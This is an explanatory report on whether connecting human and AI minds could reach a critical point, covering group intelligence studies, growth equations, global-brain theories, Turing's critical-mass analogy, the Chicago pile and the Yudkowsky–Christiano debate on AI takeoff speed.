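# Thresholds in collective intelligence: can connecting minds reach a critical point, and what follows?

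## What the claim says, and four things called a threshold

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured by what the group achieves, regardless of what its members could do alone. Families, companies and ant colonies all have it to some degree, and it usually improves gradually as a group adds members or finds better ways to share work. Some writers on AI now claim that connecting more minds, human or artificial, could at some point produce a sudden or self-reinforcing rise in what the group can do, instead of gradual gains.

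Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, contrast this with the statistician I. J. Good's older idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which one machine designs ever better machines. On their reading of history, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the troop, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than a human lifetime. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with still more AI agents. They argue by analogy and give no equation or size at which the leap should come. A change can also be enormous, as writing was, without being sudden.

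Two papers from Google DeepMind come closer to describing a mechanism. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork" form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do), in which many weaker agents with different skills pass tasks to one another. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and the network produces a financial report that none of them could have written alone. In this account, the intelligence of the whole depends on how dense the network becomes, and so on how easy it is to connect agents. The paper leaves open whether this form of AGI would emerge gradually or suddenly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents and self-improvement as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence.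 Whether a change is sudden is therefore a separate question from whether it feeds itself, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

### Measuring the intelligence of a group

In *Collective Intelligence* (2012), Malone, a management professor at MIT, loosely defined collective intelligence as "groups of individuals acting collectively in ways that seem intelligent", and added that groups can just as well be stupid. He also helped turn the idea into a test.

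The test uses a method from the study of individuals. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying scores behind many results, to extract a single score for general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for 18%. A group's score on the main factor predicted its checkers result with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average intelligence of the group's members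 did not significantly predict that result.

A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave a similar split, 44% and 20%. Its final task was a building-design problem, which 63 people also did alone. Individual intelligence predicted how well people did alone, but the members' average intelligence did not predict how well groups did. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

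Eleven years later, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skill did. Carnegie Mellon University, Woolley's employer, put the difference at about two to one. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* breaks this collaboration into the effort members put in, the strategy they choose, and how far they leave each part of the work to the person who knows most about it.

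*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) gathered 19 samples, only seven of them from researchers without ties to Woolley. Her team and its affiliates reproduced the factor in every attempt, but all the independent attempts failed, partly or completely. The factor's correlation with performance on a further task was 0.26 across the studies that tested it. Older meta-analyses had found a correlation of 0.28 for members' average intelligence, which makes the group factor look less distinctive, though average intelligence predicted almost nothing (0.06) in the few studies that included the group test.

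The general factor explains only about 30% of the variation in the individual tasks once measurement error is set aside, as the method requires. That is well under a common 50% rule of thumb, but Rowe and colleagues found that an ordinary test of individual intelligence fell just as short, so the low figure is a weaker objection than it seems. The psychologists Credé and Howardson still concluded, after reanalysing six samples, that the data do not support a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

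The argument has since moved from whether there is a factor to how many there are. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested a small sample of 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors, roughly stored knowledge and fresh reasoning, fitted better than one. They also point out that the 22 pooled studies all came from the original team. But Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), two of whom belong to that team, returned to the pooled data in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and now favour a layered model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning.

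For the question of thresholds, the number of factors matters less than the size of the groups, which in nearly all this work is two to six people. The score also ranks groups against one another and has no natural zero, so it cannot show whether a group has doubled its intelligence, let alone whether a network of ten thousand has passed a critical point. The test does provide a reason, still contested, to think that the same people can make a better or worse group depending on how they interact.

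### More members, more links, better use of the links

A group can gain in three ways, and claims about "connecting more minds" often run them together.

A group can add members. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) traces many forms of collective intelligence to the fact that a group has more senses, more memory and more ways to act than an individual. The simplest case is averaging. If n people guess independently, the variance of their average is the variance of one guess divided by n, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding members this way brings steady but diminishing gains, since halving the error takes four times as many people and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number.

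A group can add links between its members. Five people have 10 possible pairs among them and fifty have 1,225, so the scope for exchange grows much faster than the membership. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the time and energy spent on communication can also rise steeply with group size. The pattern of the links matters as well as their number. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) is a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Across its 1,040 simulated runs, the agents' rules stayed fixed and only who was linked with whom changed. Collective behaviour shifted abruptly under only some of the patterns.

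A group can also make better use of the links it has, as a committee does when it stops letting two people do all the talking. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) takes this idea furthest, with a mathematical model in which an operator can push a population of AI agents across a transition just by improving the routing and protocols and reducing the noise on the channels between them. The agents themselves don't change, so testing them individually would not reveal the transition. But in this model, agents that are too crude cannot sustain a large organisation, however well someone arranges them.

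Some of these gains are differences of degree, and others are differences of kind. A flock of pigeons that averages its members' headings navigates as one pigeon does, but with less error. A school of fish spread over a wide area can in effect hold a map of its surroundings, which no single fish can do. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a gain of degree as movement along the same curve relating resources to results, and a gain of kind as a jump to another curve. Most people who talk of a threshold have such a jump in mind.

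### Four thresholds

A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes in kind, not just in degree. Writers on connected minds use the word for at least four different things.

The connectivity threshold is the point at which separate groups join into one network. Suppose a county of isolated villages builds roads one at a time between villages picked at random. For a long while, each road links only a few villages together. Then a modest number of additional roads connects most of the county. The threshold depends on the average number of links per member.

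A chain of ideas can also become self-sustaining. Alan Turing made this point by comparing a mind to an atomic pile. For example, someone posts a recipe, readers post variations, and those prompt more variations. The reproduction number, k, is the average number of further versions that each version prompts. The thread dies out if k is below one and can keep growing if k is above one.

Shared behaviour has tipping points. Suppose a few people in an office refuse to answer email and use only a new chat program. At first everyone else treats them as a nuisance, but once they make up a certain share of the office, it becomes easier to join them, and the whole office switches.

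The last kind of threshold involves growth whose returns rise with size. A street market with twice as many stalls draws more than twice as many shoppers, and their spending brings in new stallholders. The larger the market gets, the faster it grows, even in percentage terms.

Researchers who study how populations keep their skills also use the term "critical population size" for the number of learners above which a population gains skill faster than it loses it. This resembles the self-sustaining chain, since both depend on whether gains exceed losses. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a simple version, in which simulated agents move about a grid and leave traces that fade. A shared memory persists only if agents are dense enough to use the traces before they fade. The predicted critical density is 0.23 agents per cell, and simulations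 with up to 625 agents came within 13% of it. The critical density rises when traces fade faster and falls when agents learn more strongly from others, so the number of minds needed depends on the conditions.

| Threshold | Quantity that has to cross it | What lies beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Average links per member | A bounded new level: at most, everyone is in one network |
| Self-sustaining chain | Further ideas per idea (k), above 1 | Continued growth while k stays above 1 |
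| Critical population size | Number of learners | Continued gains in skill while they outrun losses |
| Tipping point | Share of committed members | A bounded new level: at most, everyone has switched |
| Rising returns | Growth exponent (p), above 1 | Ever faster growth, until something outside the equation stops it |

### The growth equation

One equation covers most of the last row and a good part of the argument about explosions:

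dx/dt = a·x^p

Here x is the quantity that grows (a population, a stock of knowledge, the ability of a group), dx/dt is its rate of growth, a is a positive constant that scales that rate, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(p−1). The sign of p − 1 determines whether this percentage rate rises, falls or stays constant as x grows.

With p below 1 the percentage rate falls as x rises. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p equal to 1 the rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. With p above 1 the rate itself climbs as x climbs. Physicists and economists call this hyperbolic growth, and it has an odd property: x reaches infinity at a definite date. To find the date, rearrange the equation as x^(−p) dx = a dt and add up both sides, from the starting size x0 to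 infinity on the left and from time zero to the date T on the right. When p is above 1 the left side comes to a finite total, and

T = 1/(a(p−1)x0^(p−1))

With a starting size of 1 and a = 0.02, growth begins at 2% a year whatever the value of p. If p = 0.5, the first three doublings take about 41, 59 and 83 years. If p = 1, each takes about 35 years. If p = 2, they take 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. The formula also gives 1/(0.02 × 1 × 1) = 50 years.

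The equation must stop being true before year 50, a date mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, because nothing real becomes infinite. Discussing AI, Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow hyperbolic growth long before the singularity and bend it into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where those frictions would set in for AI that automates AI research. The curve would be S-shaped whether it flattened after two doublings or thirty, but those outcomes would be very different to live through.

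### A sharp change and a runaway

In this report, growth is a runaway if its percentage rate holds steady or rises as the quantity grows, which means p is at least 1 in the equation. A runaway is different from a sharp change, which is a large response to a small push.

When a network joins up or an office switches programs, the change is sharp and then stops, because there is nobody left to connect or convert. *Topological collapse* provides an example from its simulations of AI agents. In one condition, the agents jumped to collective behaviour when roughly a tenth of them were seeds for it. The change was very abrupt, but it led to a new state and did not accelerate further.

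The reverse case, a runaway with no visible crossing, is easier to miss. If p is 1.1 in the example above, the singularity is 500 years away. After 50 years x has reached 2.87, against 2.72 for plain exponential growth, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. The growth is a runaway from the first day because p is already above 1, so there is no size at which an observer could see x cross a threshold.

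A sharp change therefore affects the argument about explosions only by changing the equation. Suppose a network joins up and its members immediately become twice as productive, so that a doubles. If p is 2, the wait for the singularity falls from 50 years to 25. If p is 0.5, growth speeds up and then slows in percentage terms as before. Only a change that raises p to 1 or above can turn bounded or slowing growth into runaway growth.

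*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) contains a candidate for such a change. Its economic model rates workers and AI systems separately on their skill at tasks and at coordination, and the returns to organisation begin to increase above a certain level of coordination. An AI could cross this threshold without being the best at everything, and beating every human at every task in the model would not be enough to cross it. Copies of one model do not cross it automatically, because teams of AI agents have severe difficulty communicating and keeping to the same goals.

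Even past that line, a runaway requires more than rising returns. The output also has to go back into x, through more members, better members, or better links between them. A firm may be superlinear, so that doubling its staff more than doubles its output, and still stay the same size for decades if its owners spend the profits elsewhere.

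## Whether a connected world could become a single mind

The most ambitious claim about connected minds is that humanity could become one mind, with people as its cells. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, developed the idea in detail in the 1940s. He called the layer of human thought around the planet the "noosphere", from the Greek word for mind.

In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), Teilhard de Chardin argued that most species branch apart as they evolve, but humans mix and learn from one another, so their branches fold back together. A newborn inherits schools and libraries as well as genes. He saw radio, television and the first electronic computers as the start of a shared nervous system. He described history as a passage from one critical point, when an animal's awareness turned back on itself and became human thought, to a second, when the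 awareness of humanity as a whole would turn back on itself in the same way.

Teilhard de Chardin gave no number of people for the second point, and he thought reaching it might take several million years. His main reason for expecting it was that growing unanimity is a kind of convergence, and "Every cone has an apex." But things can converge without any jump, as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does when it approaches 1. In *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* (1951), he argued from symmetry instead, saying that the human line began with a leap and so should end with one. He marked the upper point "conjectural" on his own diagram. The essay's more useful idea is that a small cause can have an enormous effect when the conditions are ripe, as a match can. He thought an ordinary mutation had produced humans because the nervous systems of apes had already developed so far.

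The physicist Peter Russell popularised the name "global brain" with *The Global Brain* (1982). *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) reports his argument that evolution has several times produced a new level of organisation when about ten billion units became "tightly but flexibly coupled". The paper's examples are the atoms in a simple cell, such as the bacterium *E. coli*, and the nerve cells in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so the next level seemed close. Russell thought of computers as links between people, while Mayer-Kress and Barczys counted them as part of the brain, working on information alongside their users.

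In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than ours. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". By 2012 he was treating group minds as a new kind of creature, to be classified by traits such as size, goal and speed of response. His scale of sizes began at two members, which makes having a group mind a matter of degree.

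The argument has four premises: that a brain's abilities come from a great many simple, richly connected units; that people and their machines are becoming such units; that new kinds of ability appear above some number of units or links; and that the world is approaching that number.

### What the ten billion counts

Russell's two examples reach ten billion only because each leaves something out. The figure for the bacterium excludes the atoms in its water. Mayer-Kress and Barczys mention in a footnote that an *E. coli* cell also contains about 40 billion water molecules, which, at three atoms each, add about 120 billion atoms.

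Russell's figure of ten billion neurons covers only the cortex. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012), Francis Heylighen objects that the whole brain has about 100 billion neurons, so a world of ten billion people would not be brain-like. Heylighen is a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, and has done more than anyone to make the global brain a research subject. His objection is a little unfair to Russell, who never meant the whole brain. Newer counts find about 86 billion neurons in the brain and about 16 billion in the cortex, so ten billion is roughly right for the part Russell chose. But Russell needs a reason for choosing the cortex, because leaving out the other neurons looks as convenient as leaving out the water. Most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

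With everything included, both examples are near 100 billion. A defender could move the threshold to that number, but the world's population is less than a tenth of it.

Other examples don't fit at all. A common laboratory roundworm is a complete animal with about a thousand cells, so cells can form a new level of organisation at a tiny fraction of Russell's number. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and it can learn, navigate and tell other bees where the flowers are.

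"Close to ten billion" is also a generous target, since Mayer-Kress and Barczys count 5.7 billion as close enough because it is within a factor of ten. By that standard, the world has been close enough since about 1800, when its population reached one billion and news travelled by horse and sail. One could reasonably reply that people in 1800 had too few links, but then the argument depends on the links rather than the size of the population.

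Whether the world has now reached Russell's figure depends on what counts as a unit. The world has a little over eight billion people, about six billion of whom were online in 2025, so it falls short if the units are people. Industry estimates put the number of connected devices, such as cameras, meters and sensors, at around twenty billion, which is well past the figure, but counting devices gives an electricity meter that sends one reading an hour the same weight as a person. Mayer-Kress and Barczys chose a sensible unit, a user together with a workstation, which gives a count of about six billion.

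The number of internet users may not grow much further. In 1994 it was growing by 90% a year, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys noted that a simple extrapolation would put everyone online by 2001. Fewer than one person in ten was online that year. Demographers expect the world's population to peak at around ten billion later this century. If people are the units, their number will level off at about the threshold, and only adding machines could take the total far beyond it.

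### Quantity and wiring

The number of neurons does not seem to determine the level of a mind. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, yet elephants don't outthink us. Nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, so one could argue that only the cortex matters. But the long-finned pilot whale has roughly twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human does. Pilot whales are hard to test and may be more intelligent than they appear, but nothing they do suggests a mind on a higher level than ours.

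Mayer-Kress and Barczys stress that brains contain many types of neuron in regions with different wiring, and that this variety is critical to what brains can do. They therefore argue that the threshold for a global brain depends on the number of nodes, the connections per node, the type of connection, and the level of activity. This is much more plausible than a threshold based on the number of nodes alone, but it is very hard to test. They give no value for any of the four factors, so if nothing happens at ten billion users, the other three can always be used to explain why. Neuroscientists do have a theory with a definite critical point, the critical brain hypothesis, but it concerns how activity spreads from cell to cell, not how many cells there are.

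Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's thinking enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He doubted it, though he added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result. The same doubt applies to connecting many minds, since a billion dogs that could communicate well might still have no human insight to share.

Russell's best reply, in *Towards a Global Brain*, a chapter from a later edition of his book, is that brains grow in two phases. About eight weeks after conception, the number of neurons begins to grow by many millions an hour, and five weeks later most of them have formed. The neurons then start to connect, and by adulthood some are directly linked to as many as a quarter of a million others. He thinks humanity seems to be following the same course, since population growth is slowing just as communications spread.

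But a brain develops by removing connections as well as adding them. Genes guide which regions connect to which, and between early childhood and adulthood the cortex loses a large share of its synapses (the junctions between neurons). Experience influences which ones remain. A growing telephone network doesn't prune its connections this way unless someone designs it to.

People also have far fewer links than neurons, but even a sparse network can put everyone within reach. If everyone knows 100 people and no two circles overlap, five steps reach 100^5, or ten billion people. If everyone knows only ten, it takes ten steps. Mayer-Kress and Barczys use this calculation to argue that five to ten phone calls could find the one person in the world who knows the answer to a question. In the cortex, where they assume 1,000 to 10,000 links per neuron, two to four steps are enough. Finding the right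 person is harder, because at every step somebody has to guess whom to call next. Mayer-Kress and Barczys admit that the expert may be down the hall, in a department the caller never talks to.

Speed matters too. They estimate that a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to make a round trip between two neurons. In 1994, a packet of data took 70 milliseconds to travel from Illinois to California and back, which isn't so different. But people need minutes or hours to read a message and answer it, so a brain made of people would run thousands of times slower than a single person's brain. AI agents answer much faster, which is one reason Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from people and agents together.

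### Units with their own interests

Teilhard de Chardin saw a deeper difference between neurons and people. A neuron doesn't think, whereas each person is already "an autonomous center of reflection". He treated this as a correction to the analogy and didn't pursue it further, but Heylighen sees it as close to the central problem, because units that think for themselves can also act for themselves.

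He calls the argument from numbers a "coarse analogy" and asks how and why a new level of organisation would form at all. Biologists have studied such transitions, as when single cells formed bodies. These transitions are rare and difficult because the group needs a way to stop free riders, members who take the benefits and contribute nothing. Humans waver between solidarity and selfishness, and Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism. A faster network doesn't solve the free-rider problem by itself, since it connects free riders too.

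Heylighen offers several ways past the obstacle. One, which he developed with the social scientist Donald Campbell, relies on conformity. People who communicate closely tend to adopt the majority's rules, which discourages free riders because they are usually outnumbered. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then do better than other groups, so cooperation spreads. The weakness is that conformity also discourages people with correct but unpopular ideas.

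Another way is to make sharing take so little effort that free riding stops mattering. Knowledge doesn't run out when other people use it, and people who contribute to a website often gain reputation or useful corrections. Heylighen's favourite example is Wikipedia, where each edit leaves a trace that prompts the next editor, and nobody has to direct the work.

He and his student Johan Bollen also addressed the problem of wiring by designing a scheme in which the web would learn from its users, much as a synapse grows stronger with use. If many readers go from page A to page B and then to page C, the system strengthens those links and eventually creates a direct one from A to C. This does some of what experience does in a brain, but improving the paths between ideas that people already have falls some way short of thinking.

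None of these mechanisms involves a critical number. Each works by accumulating small changes, such as new rules, edits and shortcuts between pages. A sceptic about thresholds could therefore accept nearly all of Heylighen's account and expect the world to become steadily better coordinated without a sudden awakening. Heylighen himself doesn't rule out a threshold. He describes the formation of a new level as a "metasystem transition", a term from the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, and *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021) discusses a possible phase transition in which people become the neurons of a planetary brain.

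His account does include feedback. He points out that the more Wikipedia's editors have stored, the more material there is to prompt further work. Such feedback could produce runaway growth, and Wikipedia seemed to grow that way for a few years before it slowed. The English edition went from one million articles to two million in about a year and a half, between 2006 and 2007, but took more than fourteen years to go from three and a half million to seven million. The number of articles is a poor measure of intelligence, but these figures fit a growth exponent below 1, where each doubling takes longer than the last.

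### What there would be to see

Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted that crossing the threshold would bring a sudden change of state. In the same paper, they expected a global brain to develop as brains did in evolution, from loose nets of nerves through small clusters to a centralised system. Both predictions can be right if each stage brings its own sudden change, but then there are several thresholds, and an observer needs to know which one to look for.

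They proposed looking for synchronised activity on the internet as a sign of a single mind, because brain recordings show short bursts in which distant groups of cells fire in step, apparently to bind separate features into one perception. They suggested that it might appear in the curves of traffic between two points, but conceded that it was "not clear" what synchronised would mean there. Synchrony also arises easily without a single mind. Internet traffic rises and falls in step when much of a continent watches the same football match. In the brain, an epileptic seizure is highly synchronised, yet it impairs the patient.

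Vinge looked for signs in society, where he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and ideas to spread faster. He recalled that a new idea took decades to sink into the culture when he began writing and about eighteen months by 1993, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination as he aged. He also described failure, in which computers would become very powerful, hardware progress would level off, and nothing would ever wake up. Both sets of signs concern technology as a whole, so they could appear because of a single very capable machine and would not be evidence about networks.

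A better test would measure achievement by giving a class of hard problems, chosen in advance, to networks of different sizes with the same tools and the same kinds of members, and checking whether the results improve smoothly with size or jump. The tests of group intelligence that Woolley and others use can't show this because they stop at about six people. For the whole planet, we have nothing to compare. Teilhard de Chardin conceded this when he wished for other thinking planets, at various stages of development, to set beside the Earth.

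The internet grew from tens of millions of users in the mid-1990s to six billion, which makes it a sort of natural experiment. Science and commerce changed a great deal over those years, but nobody has shown that humanity's ability to solve problems rose suddenly at any particular number of users. This is weak evidence against a threshold in that range, but it leaves open whether tighter links or faster members could produce one.

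### Ability without awareness

The phrase "wake up" mixes the question of whether a connected group can do things no member could do alone with the question of whether the group would have experiences of its own.

Teilhard de Chardin distinguished what groups can achieve from whether they form a single mind. He granted that no centre of superhuman consciousness had appeared that related to people as a person's "I" relates to brain cells. But he thought groups could achieve what no member could alone, and gave as examples the theory of evolution and the idea of the atom, which no one person could have worked out or fully mastered. Heylighen recounts that the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer drew a similar distinction. Spencer thought that society was an organism but that consciousness stayed spread among its members.

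Mayer-Kress and Barczys left open whether a group could be conscious, and asked whether people would notice if it were. Russell had suggested that they might not. A cell in a healthy body, if it could think, would see only that oxygen always arrived when it needed some, and might put this down to luck or a god. The analogy makes group consciousness nearly impossible to check from the inside, since a group that supplied its members efficiently without being conscious would look the same to them.

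Ability is easier to define. In a 2014 talk quoted in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*, Heylighen defined distributed intelligence as the ability to solve problems and process information, where this ability emerges from coordinated interactions among many people and their technology. This definition doesn't require awareness, although elsewhere he writes of "a higher level of intelligence and consciousness".

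Vinge's runaway doesn't require awareness either. It starts when a greater-than-human intelligence can make a still more intelligent one in less time. Whether a network could do that depends on how good it is at research, not on whether it has an inner life.

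## Critical mass: when each idea leads to more than one further idea

How good a network is at research depends partly on what happens to an idea after someone has it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared a machine receiving an idea to an atomic pile (a stack of uranium and graphite, the design of the first nuclear reactor). He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He wrote that an idea put into a machine might cause a brief response and then silence, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Similarly, when a neutron enters a small pile from outside, the disturbance it causes dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance will probably keep growing until it destroys the pile.

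Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, but that a "smallish proportion" were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical, and he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. He offered no measurements, and he called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

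### From one mind to a group

Turing's paper discusses only single minds, but the idea can be extended to groups. Suppose that everyone who hears an idea replies with half a new idea on average, which makes each person subcritical in Turing's sense. If each idea reaches one person, the chain of ideas soon dies out. If each idea reaches three people, it leads to 1.5 further ideas on average, and the chain can grow even though nobody has become cleverer.

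Half an idea per listener is generous. A more realistic estimate of the reproduction number, k, splits it into parts:

k = r × b × n

Here r is the number of people an idea reaches, b is the chance that each person builds on it, and n is the share of the results that are new. If 200 people read a research note, one in a hundred writes a response, and half of those responses contain something new, then k = 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1, exactly the threshold. Doubling the readership would raise k to 2 if b and n stayed the same. In practice, both tend to fall as the readership grows, which causes most of the problems with the analogy.

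### The arithmetic of a chain

Mathematicians call this kind of chain a branching process. In the simplest version, every idea leads to a random number of further ideas, k on average, independently of all the others. One seed then leads to k ideas in the first generation, k² in the second and k^n in the nth. The total, S, is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. Multiplying S by k moves every term along one place, so S − kS leaves only the first term, 1. When k is below 1, therefore,

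S = 1/(1−k)

| k | Average number of ideas in the whole chain | Average number in the 100th generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 | no finite average | 1 |
| 1.05 | no finite average | about 130 |

Output rises sharply before the threshold. A group that moves from 0.5 to 0.99 further ideas per idea gets fifty times as many ideas from each seed, and to a visitor it would look as if it had passed the threshold. But every chain of ideas still dies out, so output eventually stops if no new seeds arrive.

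Crossing the critical point is hard to notice at first. Over the first hundred generations, a chain with k at 0.999 produces about 96 ideas on average, and a chain with k at 1.001 produces about 106. After ten thousand generations, the first has almost certainly died, while the second averages about 22,000 ideas in its latest generation. How soon anyone notices the difference depends on how long a generation lasts. Ten thousand generations take 69 days if AI agents answer one another every ten minutes, and more than eight centuries if people answer one another once a month.

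These figures are averages, and individual chains vary widely by chance. If the number of replies varies in the simplest random way (a Poisson distribution), more than 90% of chains die out even when k is 1.05. The figure of 130 averages many chains with no ideas left and a few with more than a thousand each. At k = 2, about a fifth of chains still die out.

If k stays fixed above 1, the number of new ideas grows by the same factor in every generation, which corresponds to p = 1 in the growth equation. For p to exceed 1, the accumulating ideas would have to raise k or shorten the generations.

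### The Chicago pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made the first working nuclear pile a standard example of such a threshold. According to his *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), physicists led by Enrico Fermi stacked alternating layers of graphite and uranium in a University of Chicago squash court in 1942. For a pile, k is the average number of neutrons from each split uranium atom that go on to split another. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

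On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team began to withdraw the control rods, which were strips of wood covered in cadmium, a neutron absorber. After each small withdrawal the counters clicked faster and then levelled off, once at a point on the graph that Fermi had predicted. This levelling follows from the formula. A few uranium atoms are always splitting by themselves, which supplies the seeds, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies those seeds by only 1/(1−k). At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the last rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would keep climbing. It kept climbing, with k at 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubling every two minutes.

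*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says the doubling continued for 28 minutes. That is fourteen doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times. Accounts differ on the length of the run, and *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (Physics Today, 2015) gives four and a half minutes at about half a watt.

With k at 1.0006, the neutrons in Fermi's pile needed about 1,155 generations to double. A generation in a graphite pile usually lasts about a thousandth of a second, so doubling should have taken about a second. It took two minutes because a few neutrons come out late. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, an early American report, distinguishes "prompt" neutrons, which leave the splitting atom almost instantly, from "delayed" ones, which follow seconds later. Only about 0.65% of neutrons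 are delayed, but without them the pile's k would have been about 0.994. The chain could not sustain itself until they arrived, so it grew at their pace. If k had gone past about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone would have been enough to make the chain grow, and the intensity would have doubled in a small fraction of a second.

Research has slow steps too, such as a clinical trial, a long training run or a new chip factory. As long as a chain of ideas needs the results of these steps to keep k above 1, it grows at their pace, however fast the rest of the work goes. A group could therefore pass k = 1 with little noticeable change and see a much sharper change later, when the fast steps alone were enough to keep k above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that people who model AI improving AI have neglected "generation time", a term it borrows from chain reactions and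 epidemics for the time one trip round the feedback loop takes.

### How much warning

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have put the university's students in danger. He returned to the pile in a written exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had argued in an essay that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and that the mediocre one will already be changing the world. Yudkowsky replied that there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier", and that a pile with a k of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001.

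Christiano thought that if a system could explode in capability in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that one. He called the idea of a first AI that crosses a multiplication factor of 1 "bonkers" and offered to bet against it. He still described a runaway, in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that, which is growth with p above 1. The two men disagree about how long the approach to a runaway lasts and what it looks like to people living through it.

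The history of the pile supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky's one-hour remark suggests. Argonne National Laboratory, in *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, counts it as the 31st experimental pile and says construction began on 16 November. The team had therefore already built thirty lesser piles, and it spent sixteen days building this one before the reaction sustained itself. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, describes how the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. The reading rose steadily as they added layers.

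Fermi divided the square of the pile's radius by the intensity to get a number that would fall to 1 at the critical point. According to the encyclopedia article *Chicago Pile 1*, the number was 390 at layer 15, 320 at layer 19, 270 at layer 25 and 149 at layer 36. Someone who knew no physics could have drawn a straight line through the first and last of these points and predicted criticality near layer 49. That is about eight layers too early, so the error is on the safe side. The "one hour" reflects how quickly Fermi chose to move the last rod and is a poor measure of how suddenly the danger became apparent.

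Fermi's team knew which number to plot. If Anyone Builds It stresses that the experiment was safe because the physicists understood the reaction in detail beforehand, and that nobody understands AI nearly so well. Someone watching the pile only for useful power would have seen none at any stage, because even the critical pile gave off about half a watt, too little to light an ordinary bulb.

A few extra ideas are useful at once, unlike a few extra neutrons, and this difference again favours Christiano. A laboratory whose AI agents had reached k = 0.9 would get ten ideas from each one its staff supplied. It would probably notice, and its rivals would try to copy it. But this warning that the threshold is near can come late. At k = 0.99, fewer than ten of the eventual hundred ideas arrive in the first ten generations. If k rises quickly compared with the length of a generation, a group can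 cross the threshold before most of the extra ideas have appeared.

The main dispute is over how fast k climbs, and the mathematics doesn't help resolve it. Yudkowsky, who had made a longer case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks a single missing ingredient can carry a system across the threshold, and he points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Christiano thinks that once people are spending enormous sums on a technology, somebody will already have found and sold the intermediate versions. Both claims are about how AI research works, so the behavior of a uranium pile is poor evidence for either.

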